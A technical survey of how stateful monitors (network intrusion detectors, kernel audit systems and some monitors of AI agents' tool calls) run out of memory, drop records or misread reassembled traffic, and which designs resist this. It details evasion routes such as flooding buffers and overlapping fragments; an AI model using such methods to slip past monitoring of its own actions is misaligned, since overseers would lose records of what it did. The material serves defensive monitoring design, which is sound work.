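# Memory exhaustion in stateful monitors, and the designs that withstand it

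## What a stateful monitor remembers and why its memory is limited

A stateful monitor is a program that watches a stream of events and judges each new event partly by what it has stored about earlier ones. This stored information is the monitor's *state*. An event can be a packet on a network link, a system call (a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file), or a tool call by an AI agent. A stateless monitor stores nothing between events and judges each one alone. Many firewalls and intrusion detection systems are stateful, as are some newer monitors that check the actions of AI agents.

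State takes up memory, and every computer has a fixed amount of it. The people and programs being monitored generate the events, so they also influence how fast the memory fills. Security engineers have written about this problem since at least the late 1990s, mostly about networks, and much of the vocabulary comes from networking.

### One rule, with and without history

Under one simple rule, a program that has read a file marked confidential may not send that file out. A stateless monitor cannot enforce this rule. It allows the program to read the file because that request is legitimate. The later request to send data also looks legitimate, because nothing in it shows what the program read earlier. The monitor could forbid all sending, or all reading of confidential files, but either ban would probably stop the program from doing its job.

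Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used a coarser version of the rule (no sending after any file read) to show how little memory such a rule can take. He expressed it as a security automaton, which consists of a set of states, a set of starting states, a set of possible inputs, and a transition function that gives the next states for each state and input. This rule needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", so the monitor can store the program's relevant history in one two-valued variable, however long the program runs. Reading a file moves the automaton from the first state to the second. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts the program if it is about to send something.

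The finer version of the rule needs more memory. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that type commands into a terminal. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then issues the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and deny the second. A single bit recording whether the agent has read something confidential would also block uploads of public files, which the user still wants. Tether therefore keeps a sensitivity label for every file instead of a single bit, and copying a file also copies its label, through any number of intermediate files.

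Sometimes the monitor also has to store data returned by an earlier event. *Sapien* (2026) describes an agent asked to refund whoever sent the user money last week. Nobody can write the payee's name into the rule beforehand, because the agent only finds it by listing the transactions. The monitor must keep that list and check the payment against it.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of rules: those that concern only the current call, those that refer to data established earlier, and those that limit how far back an earlier event counts. The time limit matters a good deal for memory because the monitor can delete anything older than the limit. It would suit the confidential file poorly, since the file will presumably be just as confidential next week.

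### Why a network monitor needs history

*Bro* (Paxson, 1998) is the classic account of a stateful monitor under hostile conditions. The Bro system passively monitored a research laboratory's Internet link, which carried about 20 GB a day, and raised alarms about break-ins in real time.

Computers split a message into packets before sending it. Suppose a monitor searches outgoing packets for the word "confidential", and the split falls after "confid". If the monitor checks each packet separately, it will miss the word, because neither packet contains all of it. Paxson discusses such splits as part of subterfuge attacks, which try to mislead the monitor about what the traffic means, and points out that they can happen by accident as well as by design.

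A partial remedy is to remember some recent text, perhaps back to the start of the current line. This fails as soon as a packet goes missing or arrives late, because the remembered text no longer joins up with what follows. A sounder approach is to keep a list of the blocks received so far and place each new packet by its sequence number, although the monitor and the receiver can still interpret ambiguous traffic differently. The monitor therefore has to store content for each connection for as long as any of that connection's data is missing.

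### The parts an event passes through

Monitors differ in layout, but it helps to follow one packet of the confidential file through a typical one.

- The *queue* stores events that have arrived and that the monitor has not yet processed.
- The *reordering buffer* stores pieces that arrived ahead of a missing predecessor.
- The *lookup table* stores one record for each thing the monitor tracks, such as a connection, a file or an agent.
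- The *summary* stores a digest of events whose details the monitor has already discarded: a count, say, or the one bit for "file read".
- The *decision* step stores the rules and whatever variables they use, and it produces the verdict.

In Bro the first of these is a buffer in front of the program, where packets wait if the program falls behind. Once the buffer is full, any further packets are lost. Whether a monitor loses events or slows down their source has large consequences. Present-day monitors also have this buffer. Suricata, a widely used network monitor, keeps pending packets in memory, according to its manual. After taking a packet from the buffer, Bro looks up the connection by its two addresses and two port numbers, and creates a new record if it finds none, so a stranger's first packet is enough to take up some of the monitor's memory.

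Paxson arranged Bro in layers so that the lowest, which handle the most data, do the least work per item. Above them, the events that a packet produces go into a queue, which Bro empties before it reads another packet. Paxson considered delaying this work until traffic was lighter but decided against it, because newer packets might change the connection's record before the rules ran, so that it no longer matched the event.

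### How much memory this takes

*Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries* (Dharmapurikar and Paxson, 2005) fits the essentials of a connection into 32 bytes: the addresses and ports, the next expected sequence number in each direction, and room to describe one gap. One million such records need 32 MB. If a monitor also keeps 25 KB of content for each connection, the same million connections need 25 GB, almost 800 times as much.

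Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi (2006) report in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* that many vendors advertised support for a million simultaneous connections. They explain that a single enterprise may need that many because a security device must remember quiet connections in case the rest of an attack comes much later. They put the minimum memory at 128 bits per connection and guess that typical products use at least ten times that.

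*Operational Experiences with High-Volume Network Intrusion Detection* (Dreger, Feldmann and colleagues, 2004) reports measurements of Bro running on a Munich research network with about 50,000 computers. The table shows the per-connection figures multiplied by one million.

| What the monitor keeps per connection | Size | For one million |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses, ports, protocol and a sequence number (Varghese and colleagues) | 16 bytes | 16 MB |
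| Compact record with room for one gap (Dharmapurikar and Paxson) | 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| Smallest record in Bro (Dreger and colleagues) | 240 bytes | 240 MB |
| Record in Bro while it decodes web traffic (Dreger and colleagues) | 6–8 KB | 6–8 GB |
| Content of the connection (assumed) | 25 KB | 25 GB |

Most of the growth comes from how closely the monitor examines the traffic. Operators usually respond by setting fixed limits. A sample configuration in Suricata's user guide allows 256 MB for reassembly and stops inspecting a connection after its first megabyte. Spread evenly over a million connections, 256 MB comes to 256 bytes each, so at that scale the configuration works only if most connections need almost no reassembly memory at any given moment.

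Schneider granted that some rules need memory that grows without bound, such as a rule that compares a variable with the sum of all its past values. But he argued that real security policies need only modest amounts, so finite memory is no limitation in practice. This seems right for a single program and a single rule. A network monitor, however, in effect runs a separate automaton for every connection, so the modest amount is multiplied by the number of connections, which outsiders decide.

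### Three pressures

A monitor can run short of memory because there are too many events, because events arrive in pieces or out of order and it has to hold some while it waits for others, or because some events are unusually slow to process and the rest pile up behind them. Ordinary use can cause all three, and the published measurements include examples of each.

The Munich network carried 44,000 packets a second on average, with about four times as much traffic in the early afternoon as at night. Dreger and colleagues could decode all web traffic only at night. Memory can also fill gradually. With its default settings and a memory limit of 1 GB, Bro crashed after two and a half days of recorded traffic from this network. New connections were not arriving any faster by then, but Bro had kept every connection whose proper ending it had not observed. Some computers never close their connections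 properly, and in other cases the monitor had missed the closing packets.

Dharmapurikar and Paxson examined traffic from five sites and found gaps in the packet sequence in roughly 3% of connections in some recordings and 10–20% in others. Most of the gaps closed within a hundredth of a second, which suggests that packets had overtaken one another on parallel routes. The buffer space needed at any one time stayed below 600 KB, even at the largest site. Reordering is therefore common in benign traffic, but a buffer sized only for that traffic would be very small.

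Some packets take much longer to process than others. When Bro's lookup table grew too full, the program copied it into a larger one, and the packet that triggered the copying took hundreds of milliseconds to process. At the Munich average rate, 4,400 more packets arrive every tenth of a second. Deeper analysis also adds processing time, but spreads it over many packets. Bro's total running time was about six times as long when it decoded web traffic as when it wrote one-line summaries of connections.

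A monitor's failure is thus weak evidence that somebody attacked it. Dreger and colleagues saw a local machine produce hundreds of thousands of connection requests because a user was trying out a new peer-to-peer program. Designers still cannot dismiss a break-in during a traffic peak as unlikely, because, as Paxson argues, an intruder may cause the peak to hide the break-in.

### What the adversary controls

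Paxson assumed that attackers would eventually know all of the monitor's techniques and have its source code, but having the code does not let them change the running monitor. The usual assumption in this literature, which also applies here, is that the adversary controls its own events, including their content, number, order and timing, but not the monitor's code, its stored state or any secret keys it uses. Schneider calls the second half of this assumption isolation, meaning that the program under observation must be unable to write to the automaton's variables. In the confidential file example, the program may read and send any number of times, but it cannot set "file read" back to "no file read".

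Isolation does not help if some events bypass the monitor. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system, and that the rule holds only if the definition of "send" covers them all.

Researchers differ on whether to treat the rules as secret. Paxson's later revision of *Bro* assumes that attackers lack the site's own policy script, while Sistla and colleagues assume that attackers know the policy in full. The second assumption is safer, especially for a policy shared across many installations. Dreger and colleagues take a middle position, in which the mechanism is public but each site picks its own time limits for deleting old state, so outsiders cannot easily predict them.

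Paxson also assumes, specifically for networks, that the attacker controls at most one end of a connection. If both ends cooperate, they can agree on a hidden code, and he considers that case close to hopeless.

### Graceful degradation

No finite monitor can handle every load, so it is useful to ask how its detection declines as load grows. Let *d(L)* be the share of rule violations that a monitor detects at load *L*, with its memory and processing power held fixed. Degradation is graceful if *d(L)* falls gradually once the load exceeds capacity and operators can tell that this is happening. In Munich, Bro's default configuration instead kept tracking connections until it ran out of memory, after which it detected nothing.

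As overload worsens, detection tends to fall faster for rules that depend on history. Suppose that overload makes a monitor lose one event in ten, at random. A rule that concerns a single event still catches 90% of violations. The confidential-file rule needs both the read and the send, so it catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A detection that depends on ten separate packets succeeds about 35% of the time. Real losses come in bursts, so these numbers are only illustrative. The figure for the confidential-file rule also somewhat understates the problem, because a monitor that misses the read will allow every later send of that file.

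The curve also depends on the mix of events. Dreger and colleagues found that processing times varied so much with packet content that they doubted a single figure for maximum throughput was very informative. If an adversary chooses the events, a curve measured on ordinary traffic may greatly overstate how well the monitor will perform.

Dharmapurikar and Paxson designed a device that sits directly in the path of the traffic, so under pressure it can slow some connections instead of sacrificing detection. It is meant to do this before it cuts any connection off. Bro only listens to traffic, so it could not slow connections. Paxson instead gave its operators a periodic count of packets received, packets dropped for lack of buffer space, and packets that the network interface lost because the operating system had not collected them in time. A site that logs these counts can at least find out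 afterwards when its monitor was missing traffic, and roughly how much.

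## What happens when events arrive faster than the monitor reads them

Unlike Bro, a monitor inside an operating system can slow the source of its events by delaying a program's system calls until the monitor catches up. Engineers call this *back-pressure*. The best-known audit systems still drop records when they fall behind, mainly because their designers did not want monitoring to slow the machine.

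### From the system call to the collector

When a program reads the confidential file from the earlier example, the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, carries out the request. An audit system adds code to the kernel that records the time of each such request, its arguments and the process that made it. This code writes each record to a buffer in memory. A separate program, the collector, later takes the record out and stores it, sends it to a server or checks it against rules.

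The buffer lets these two halves run at different times. Writing a record takes a few microseconds, and then the observed program carries on. The collector has to wait until the operating system gives it processor time.

*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares how the common audit systems buffer and collect events. Linux Audit, the standard one on Linux, has a single buffer for the whole machine. Sysdig and LTTng have one for each processor core, which all the programs running on that core share. In all three, a single thread (a sequence of instructions that the system schedules as a unit) collects all the events.

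### How long a buffer lasts

Suppose a buffer can hold *B* events, and each second *a* events arrive and the collector reads *r*. If *a* is larger than *r*, the buffer fills after *B*/(*a* − *r*) seconds. From then on, the monitor loses a share (*a* − *r*)/*a* of incoming events.

Suppose an empty buffer has room for 1,000,000 events, and 300,000 arrive each second while the collector reads 200,000. The buffer gains 100,000 events a second and fills in 10 seconds. After that, a new event can enter only when the collector removes an old one, so a third of incoming events are lost.

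Once the buffer is full, the share of events lost does not depend on its size. Doubling the buffer only postpones the first losses to the twentieth second, and it also lengthens the delay before the monitor reads an event. At this reading speed, an event that enters the full buffer waits 5 seconds behind a million others, or 10 seconds in the doubled buffer, and the confidential file may be gone by the time the monitor reads the event.

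If arrivals fall to 150,000 events a second after the burst, the collector reduces the backlog by 50,000 a second and needs 20 seconds to clear it. If another burst arrives during that time, the buffer is already partly full, so losses begin sooner than they did in the first burst.

Buffers absorb short bursts well. In this example, a burst that adds fewer than a million events to the backlog causes only delay, provided the collector reads faster than events arrive on average and has time to clear the backlog between bursts.

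### One noisy program

Suppose that 290,000 of the 300,000 events come from one noisy program and 10,000 from a quiet one. Reading the quiet program's events would take only 5% of the collector's capacity. But when a shared buffer is full, the kernel discards new events regardless of which program caused them, so the quiet program also loses about a third of its records. If the quiet program reads the confidential file, the monitor may never receive a record of it.

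One remedy is to give each program its own buffer. Whether this works depends on how the collector divides its time, as the following per-second figures show. They apply once the buffers that overflow have filled.

| Arrangement | Quiet program (10,000 events) | Noisy program (290,000 events) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared buffer | loses about 3,300 | loses about 96,700 |
| Separate buffers; collector empties the noisy one before moving on | loses all 10,000 | loses 90,000 |
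| Separate buffers; collector takes events from each in turn | loses none | loses 100,000 |
| The same, with back-pressure | loses none | loses none, but slows to 190,000 |

In the second row, the separate buffer makes things worse for the quiet program. The noisy buffer refills faster than the collector can empty it, so the collector never reads the quiet one.

Taking turns solves this only while there are few buffers. If the noisy program consists of 40 busy processes, each with its own buffer, the collector has 41 to visit and can read about 4,900 events a second from each, so the quiet program again loses half its records. To prevent this, the collector's designer would have to decide which processes count as one source and how much time each source gets.

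The operating system already makes decisions of this kind when it shares out the processor. Jiang and colleagues argue that a second set of rules inside the collector would add overhead and could conflict with the first. They are also sceptical of a fixed limit on how many events a process may generate, because a suitable limit is hard to find when loads keep changing, and because many processes can each stay below it. (Network monitors face a similar difficulty with limits per connection.)

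### Dropping records or slowing the machine

Jiang and colleagues use the term *super producer* for a process that generates events faster than the audit system can handle with a reasonable share of the machine's resources. They sort existing systems by how they respond to such a process. "Pro-performance" systems cap the collector's resources and drop the events it cannot read. "Pro-integrity" systems give the collector as much as it needs, which leaves less for other programs.

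They tested both on virtual and physical machines with between 1 and 32 cores. They summarize the loss in pro-performance systems as up to 90% of records, but some of their detailed results are higher. Sysdig lost 31–33% on one-core machines and almost 99% on 32-core machines, which is consistent with its design, since 32 cores can generate events while one thread collects them. LTTng lost nothing on one core and 60–72% on 32. Linux Audit lost nearly everything even when the super producer ran at 1% of its top speed.

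These are averages over all records, and a defender cares more about particular ones. So the team also set up a server with two web applications, kept one of them very busy, and had an intruder break into the other. They repeated this 120 times for each audit system. Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit each recorded nothing about the intruder's connection in at least 107 of its trials. Giving the two applications separate processor quotas made almost no difference. The quotas limited the applications, but both still sent their records to the same collector.

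Larger buffers did not stop these systems from dropping records. Each ran with the largest buffer it could take without crashing, which was 768 MB per core for Sysdig and LTTng. On the 32-core physical machine, Sysdig still dropped 88% of records, LTTng 52% and Linux Audit 99%. Increasing the buffer from 8 MB to 768 MB also cut the rate at which programs could generate events by 35%.

To test the opposite policy, Jiang and colleagues built two variants of Sysdig. One had a collecting thread on every core, following the design of the academic system CamFlow. The other kept a single collector but paused any process whose buffer was full. Pro-integrity collectors slowed other applications by up to 59.1% on average, and the slowdown grew with the super producer's activity.

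Quotas did not prevent this either. In one test, the busy application could use at most 80% of the processor and its neighbour had 20%. Without a collector, the neighbour's performance stayed level however busy the other application became. It fell by as much as 55.6% and 83.7% with the two variants, and by up to 40.1% with ordinary Sysdig, which drops records. The collector's work counted towards neither quota, so a program could use far more of the machine than its quota allowed by generating records for the collector to process. Putting a quota on the collector would make it lose records again.

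CamFlow, which gives each core its own buffer and thread, is therefore a useful test of the remedy in the last section. Its design gives the monitor more processing time, but takes that time from every other program on the machine.

### Each source pays for its own monitoring

The team's own design, NoDrop, treats an audit record as a cost of the thread that caused it. A thread has its own buffer and does its own collecting:

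1. The thread makes a system call. The kernel carries it out and writes a record to that thread's buffer.
2. If the buffer still has room, the thread continues as usual.
3. If the buffer is full, or the thread is about to end, the kernel pauses the thread's normal work and runs the collector's code inside it.
4. That code processes the records, and the thread then resumes where it stopped.

The operating system counts time in the third step as the thread's own, so a thread that generates many records uses more of its quota on collecting and has less left for generating more. This back-pressure slows only the source of the records. The noisy program no longer gains an advantage from its 40 processes, because a quota for the whole group also covers the collecting that all 40 do.

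As a result, the collector's code sits in the memory of the program it monitors, which could break the isolation that monitors depend on. NoDrop loads the code at a random address with its own working memory, and uses memory protection keys, a hardware feature, to block the program's access to it. It also checks that the program contains no instructions that could change those keys. The collector sometimes needs more privileges than a sandboxed program has, for instance to write to a log file. NoDrop grants these only while the collector runs, and delays signals that would interrupt the collector until it finishes.

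NoDrop lost no records in any of the eight hardware configurations and recorded the intruder in all 120 trials. NoDrop slowed applications running alongside a super producer by 4.0% on average, however active the super producer was. The web server Nginx slowed by at most 5.1% on a one-core virtual machine and 0.5% on one with 32 cores.

Across the applications tested, NoDrop's overhead averaged 6.58% compared with plain Linux, and was 6.30% lower than Sysdig's. Most of the advantage over Sysdig appeared on small machines, where a separate collector competes with the applications for the same core. On a large machine with idle cores, Sysdig can have the lower overhead. Postmark, a benchmark that imitates a mail server, ran 19.1% slower with NoDrop on a 32-core virtual machine but only 8.6% slower with Sysdig, which could collect events on an idle core. Making each source spend its own processor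 time on collection is therefore sometimes wasteful when the machine is mostly idle, but it keeps the records complete when the machine gets busy.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls a process can still slow that process down, which seems unavoidable. The design also has two other limits. Memory use grows with the number of threads, since each has a buffer, and a record stays in the kernel until its thread's buffer fills or the thread ends. A thread that makes ten calls a second, with room for 10,000 records, would hold its first record for almost 17 minutes. NoDrop guarantees complete records, which is enough for a later investigation but not for a monitor that has to intervene as events happen.

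### Records that cannot wait

*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) addresses the delay between creating a record and storing it safely. Once intruders gain full control of a machine, they can delete any records still in its memory. The safest policy would be to make every system call wait until its record is somewhere the intruder cannot reach, but storage devices are slow at handling small messages. Over a USB 3.0 connection, 512 bytes took about 90 microseconds to send alone, but only about 2 microseconds per 512 bytes in a one-megabyte batch. A busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second, so sending each one separately would be too slow.

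As a compromise, HardLog sorts events by how much damage they can do. Of the 44 system calls it records, it treats 11 as critical, such as those that start a program or change permissions. Before a critical call can proceed, HardLog sends its record, and everything else waiting in the buffer, to a separate storage device that prevents old records from being overwritten. With a full 1 MB buffer, this takes about 6 milliseconds. The other 33 calls, which include reading files and sending data, proceed at once, and their records follow in batches.

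These less critical records are delayed by at most 2*t* + *c*, where *t* is the longest time it takes to send a full buffer and *c* is a small constant for freeing up the processor and the connection. The factor of two covers a record that arrives just after a batch has started to go out, since it has to wait for that batch and then for its own. With a 1 MB buffer, *t* is about 6 milliseconds, and the longest delay the team observed under heavy stress was below 15 milliseconds. With a 10 MB buffer, it was 83 milliseconds. As in the queue arithmetic, a larger buffer allows longer bursts but increases the monitor's delay.

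This limit holds only because HardLog reserves processing time as well as memory. The thread that sends the records runs at the highest priority, and HardLog keeps the number of other threads at that priority below the number of cores, so a core is always available to it. When there is nothing to send, the thread sleeps and other threads can use the core.

If the buffer fills, HardLog pauses every thread that makes an audited call until there is room. Jiang and colleagues list it among the pro-performance systems, but according to the HardLog paper it drops nothing. All programs share the buffer, so when one program fills it, programs that produce few events have to wait too. HardLog's average slowdown of 6.3% was measured on ordinary runs of applications such as Firefox and Nginx, and is probably a poor guide to how much a super producer would slow down other programs.

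HardLog's distinction between critical and non-critical events suits investigators who want to know how somebody took over a machine. It suits a monitor that enforces rules about data less well. In the confidential-file example, the harmful event is the sending of data, which HardLog treats as non-critical. Such a monitor would need a different list of critical events, and if sends are frequent, making them wait will slow the system more.

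### Events that never enter the queue

Operators can also avoid overload by recording less. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, measured how much this leaves out. They collected 164 published demonstrations of attacks on the Linux kernel, listed the system calls in each, and compared these with seven sets of audit rules from security standards, a Microsoft product and academic work. The best set would have recorded 15.4% of the calls on average. Five of the seven would have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks.

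This comparison was of lists, so no buffer overflowed, but the lists are short largely because existing audit systems cannot keep up with longer ones. When Gandhi and colleagues made Linux Audit record every system call, the overhead for Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, reached 261%. They then tried a version that discarded each record right after creating it. Memcached's throughput was still 33% lower than without auditing, so a good part of the overhead comes from creating the records.

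Linux Audit writes each record as text, typically 200 to 1,024 bytes long, to a shared buffer that only one core can use at a time, then sends it to the collector through an internal network connection. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that this connection could carry about 32,000 small packets a second on their machine, while Memcached made more than 66,000 system calls a second on each core. One core could therefore generate records twice as fast as the connection could deliver them, and the gap would be larger still because the records are several times the size of the packets in the estimate.

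The OmniLog paper argues that HardLog's 15-millisecond delay is too long, because in its tests a simple attack needed only about 5 milliseconds to start tampering with memory. OmniLog copies the record of every system call into protected memory before the call takes effect, and moves it to disk later. A component with more privileges than the operating system guards this memory, so intruders cannot alter the records even if they take over the kernel a moment afterwards.

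To keep overhead low, OmniLog stores records in a compact form of roughly 55–70 bytes and gives each core two buffers, so that one can fill while the other empties to disk. If both are full, a thread trying to make a system call on that core has to wait. With every system call recorded, the average overhead was 3.2% on an Arm machine and 3.6% on an x86 machine. Overhead was much higher for programs that make system calls unusually often, such as the database SQLite.

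SQLite also provided a test of small buffers. With 512 KB in total on the Arm machine, no core ran out of room. With 64 KB, cores ran out of room 1,354 times and the program ran 27.8% slower than with the larger buffers. OmniLog's disk wrote records faster than SQLite produced them on average, so the buffers only had to cover bursts. Sysdig's 768 MB failed because its collector was slower than the average rate of records, and a buffer of any size eventually fills if that continues.

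OmniLog's back-pressure is less precise than NoDrop's but more precise than HardLog's, which affects the whole machine. OmniLog divides its buffers by core, so a program that produces few events may have to wait because another program on the same core has filled that core's buffers.

### Audit systems in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the best audit systems have reduced record loss under heavy load to a few percent or less, with much less overhead than NoDrop. NoDrop's guarantee of zero loss has not become standard, and many systems that investigators might use still lose most of their records.

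*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that runs small verified programs inside the kernel. Each core collects records in its own buffer and periodically passes them to one large shared buffer. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost 0–2.2% of its data. QuickLog2, a secure logging system built on Linux Audit, lost 31–98%, and eAudit, an efficient system from 2024 without Nitro's protection against tampering, lost 0–4.9%.

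Nitro's designers sized the shared buffer using a version of the queue arithmetic. Each of 36 cores transfers at most 32 KB every fifth of a second, or about 5.8 MB a second in total. The collector empties the shared buffer once a second, so the buffer must hold at least 5.8 MB. They chose 64 MB. The calculation assumes that the collector runs on schedule and that no core produces more data between transfers than its own small buffer can hold.

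Small records also help. In the mail-server benchmark, Nitro's records averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for Linux Audit's. A variant called Nitro-R discards records that repeat the same call within one second, before they reach the shared buffer. Jiang and colleagues had found an earlier method of removing redundant records far too slow, at about 2,000 events a second per core. Nitro-R replaces that method's analysis of the whole event history with a quick table lookup, and it reduced overhead by a further 24% on average in the stress tests. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro-R lost no useful records, but they recommend plain Nitro where complete logs matter most.

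In a direct comparison, Nitro's overhead was less than a tenth of NoDrop's. Most operators would probably accept losing 2% of records in exchange. That is riskier against an adversary, because Nitro has no separate budget for each source, and the 2% is an average over all programs that doesn't show whether the losses fell on the noisy program or on a quiet one nearby. *No Provenance Left Behind* (2025) approaches the problem through the kernel's scheduler, which divides processor time among threads.

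The main designs differ in who has to wait, or lose records, when space runs out:

| System | Where records wait | What happens when there is no room |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | one buffer for the machine | drops records, unless the operator configures it to wait |
| Sysdig | one buffer per core | drops records |
| HardLog (Ahmad and colleagues) | one buffer for the machine | pauses any thread that makes an audited call |
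| OmniLog (Gandhi and colleagues) | two buffers per core | pauses threads that make calls on that core |
| NoDrop (Jiang and colleagues) | one buffer per thread | makes that thread process its own records |
| Nitro (Zhao and colleagues) | one buffer per core, then a shared one | drops records |

The most recent comparison, *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It examined systems that record how files, processes and connections affected one another, usually as a graph. The team ran ordinary benchmarks with a known number of certain events, such as 50,000 new processes, and counted how many appeared in the output. All four open-source systems that build a graph lost 90–100% of these events in most tests. CamFlow, which Jiang and colleagues had classed as pro-integrity, lost about 95% in two tests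 and none in the third. Most of these systems are no longer maintained, and the team used their default settings, so careful tuning might reduce the losses.

eAudit lost nothing in the same tests, although it recorded more kinds of calls than any of the others. It writes out a plain stream of calls and leaves the graph for later. Bro's layered design follows a similar principle. Houssel and colleagues did not test NoDrop.

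Besides full buffers, simultaneous writes can also cause records to be lost before they are stored. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an audit ledger for AI agents silently lost 9.66% of its records with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight.

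## Putting split and reordered events back in order

A packet missing from a network connection may only be late, whereas a record dropped by an audit system is gone. A monitor often can't make sense of the packets behind the missing one until it arrives, so it has to store them and wait. *Reassembly* is the process of putting split or reordered pieces back into the order in which the receiver will read them. It gives outsiders some control over the monitor's memory, because they decide when, or whether, the missing piece arrives.

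### From gap to analysis

TCP, the protocol that carries most file transfers, numbers the bytes of a connection, and each packet includes the number of its first byte. Suppose a program sends out the confidential file in packets of 1,000 bytes. The monitor has read everything before byte 5,000, so byte 5,000 is next.

1. A packet arrives that starts at byte 6,000. The 1,000 bytes before it are missing, which leaves a *gap*.
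2. The monitor stores this packet, and then another that starts at byte 7,000.
3. The packet that starts at byte 5,000 arrives and fills the gap.
4. The monitor analyses all 3,000 bytes in order, frees the memory and expects byte 8,000 next.

If the word "confidential" begins just before byte 6,000 and ends just after, the monitor can find the word only in step 4. Networks also split packets that are too large for a link into *fragments*, and a monitor reassembles these in much the same way.

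This can go wrong in two ways. First, pieces sometimes overlap, and if their overlapping bytes differ, the monitor may reconstruct a different message than the receiver does. Second, step 3 may never happen, in which case the stored packets tie up memory. Dharmapurikar and Paxson report that Bro originally kept such packets without limit until it ran out of memory and failed. The two problems are connected because a monitor has to keep earlier pieces for longer to compare them with later ones that overlap.

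### When the monitor and the receiver disagree

Ptacek and Newsham described the problem of differing interpretations in 1998, in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*. Overlaps can occur innocently, for example when a sender receives no acknowledgement and sends the same data again, and both copies arrive. The copies are normally identical, but the standards for TCP and for IPv4, the older version of the Internet's addressing protocol, neither forbid overlapping pieces with different contents nor specify which contents the receiver should keep. Operating system developers made their own choices, so some systems keep the older data and others keep the newer.

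A monitor can try to reassemble pieces the way each receiver would. Suricata and Snort, another widely used network monitor, let operators assign a reassembly policy to each protected address. Zeek (formerly Bro) applies a single policy to all receivers and can raise an alert when pieces overlap.

Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, tested how well this works. They identified the nine ways two pieces can overlap and tried each on four families of operating systems and on the three monitors, which gives 36 comparisons per protocol for each monitor. The table shows how often the monitor's reading differed from the operating system's.

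| Protocol | Suricata | Snort | Zeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | 22% | 11% | 25% |
| IPv6 | 25% | 17% | 78% |
| TCP | 3% | 3% | 31% |

These percentages measure how many kinds of disagreement remain, not how often the monitors misread real traffic, where conflicting overlaps are presumably rare. An adversary needs only one kind. Suricata and Snort do well on TCP, so imitation can work when the policies are right. Their IPv4 and TCP policies are based on descriptions of operating systems from 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle IPv4 fragments.

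Imitation becomes harder when more than two pieces overlap. In a second study, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data*, Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) tested every arrangement of three pieces and found up to 15 different behaviours among 23 implementations. Monitors handle three pieces by applying their rules for two. The team tried several ways of doing this and could predict the behaviour of only 25 of 61 implementations.

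Even a perfect set of policies needs upkeep, because somebody has to retest operating systems when they change and record which one runs at each address. Aubard and colleagues point out that an organisation may have hundreds of machines whose addresses change.

### Removing the ambiguity first

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposes a *traffic normaliser*, a device that makes most of this knowledge unnecessary. It sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites ambiguous packets before they reach the monitor or the receiver. If two copies of a fragment arrive with different contents, the normaliser can discard one so that the monitor and the receiver both read the other. This does not harm legitimate connections, because a correct sender would not have produced the conflict.

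Other corrections do affect legitimate traffic. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many more routers may pass it on, so a monitor cannot always tell whether a packet will reach its destination. The normaliser can raise the counter to make sure the packet arrives, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring along the way. Handley and colleagues leave such choices to each site. They suspect that engineers give up a protocol's original meaning too readily for short-term convenience, which seems a fair worry about any device that edits other people's traffic.

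Some ambiguities remain. For example, the effect of one TCP feature depends on a setting in the receiving application, which the normaliser cannot observe. Handley and colleagues did not expect this to matter much in practice, because the applications they knew of kept the same setting for a whole connection. A monitor could therefore follow both interpretations without the number of possibilities multiplying.

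A normaliser between the Internet and the monitor cleans up incoming traffic before the monitor reads it, but the monitor reads outgoing traffic before the normaliser does. In the confidential-file example the data is leaving, so a normaliser there would not help. The site would need a second normaliser on the inner side of the monitor, or a single device that both normalises and monitors.

#### What normalisation costs

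The normaliser needs its own state. It holds fragments until it can assemble the whole packet, and it tracks TCP data that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. An adversary who can no longer confuse the monitor may therefore try to exhaust the normaliser's memory instead.

Capping the memory that fragments can use works fairly well. When the normaliser reaches the cap, it discards the oldest fragments. Fragments of one packet tend to arrive close together, so the oldest incomplete ones are unlikely to be useful, and the Internet never guaranteed their delivery anyway. TCP connections last longer and are harder to discard safely. The normaliser can avoid storing some of them by creating a record only after a trusted machine inside the site has responded. Bro, by contrast, created a record as soon as it saw the first packet from an unknown host.

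If memory still runs short, the normaliser can *fail closed*, blocking traffic it cannot process. A passive monitor can only *fail open*, meaning that traffic continues to its destination whether or not the monitor has checked it. Handley and colleagues suggest triage, in which the normaliser shuts down connections that appear to be making no progress and continues to serve the others. This relies on outsiders finding it hard to fake many active connections without help from inside the site. Handley and colleagues also warn that an adversary may be able to exploit failing closed to make the normaliser cut off legitimate users.

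Handley and colleagues' program, norm, processed about 100,000 packets of TCP traffic a second on an ordinary PC that could copy about 727,000 a second without looking at them. They concluded that a version inside the operating system's kernel could keep up with a link of 100 megabits a second in each direction. Fragments slowed norm considerably. In the tests where they were most out of order, the rate at which it could accept them fell by about half, because it had to hold more incomplete packets at once. An overloaded processor makes the normaliser forward packets more slowly, but does not cause it to let ambiguous ones through.

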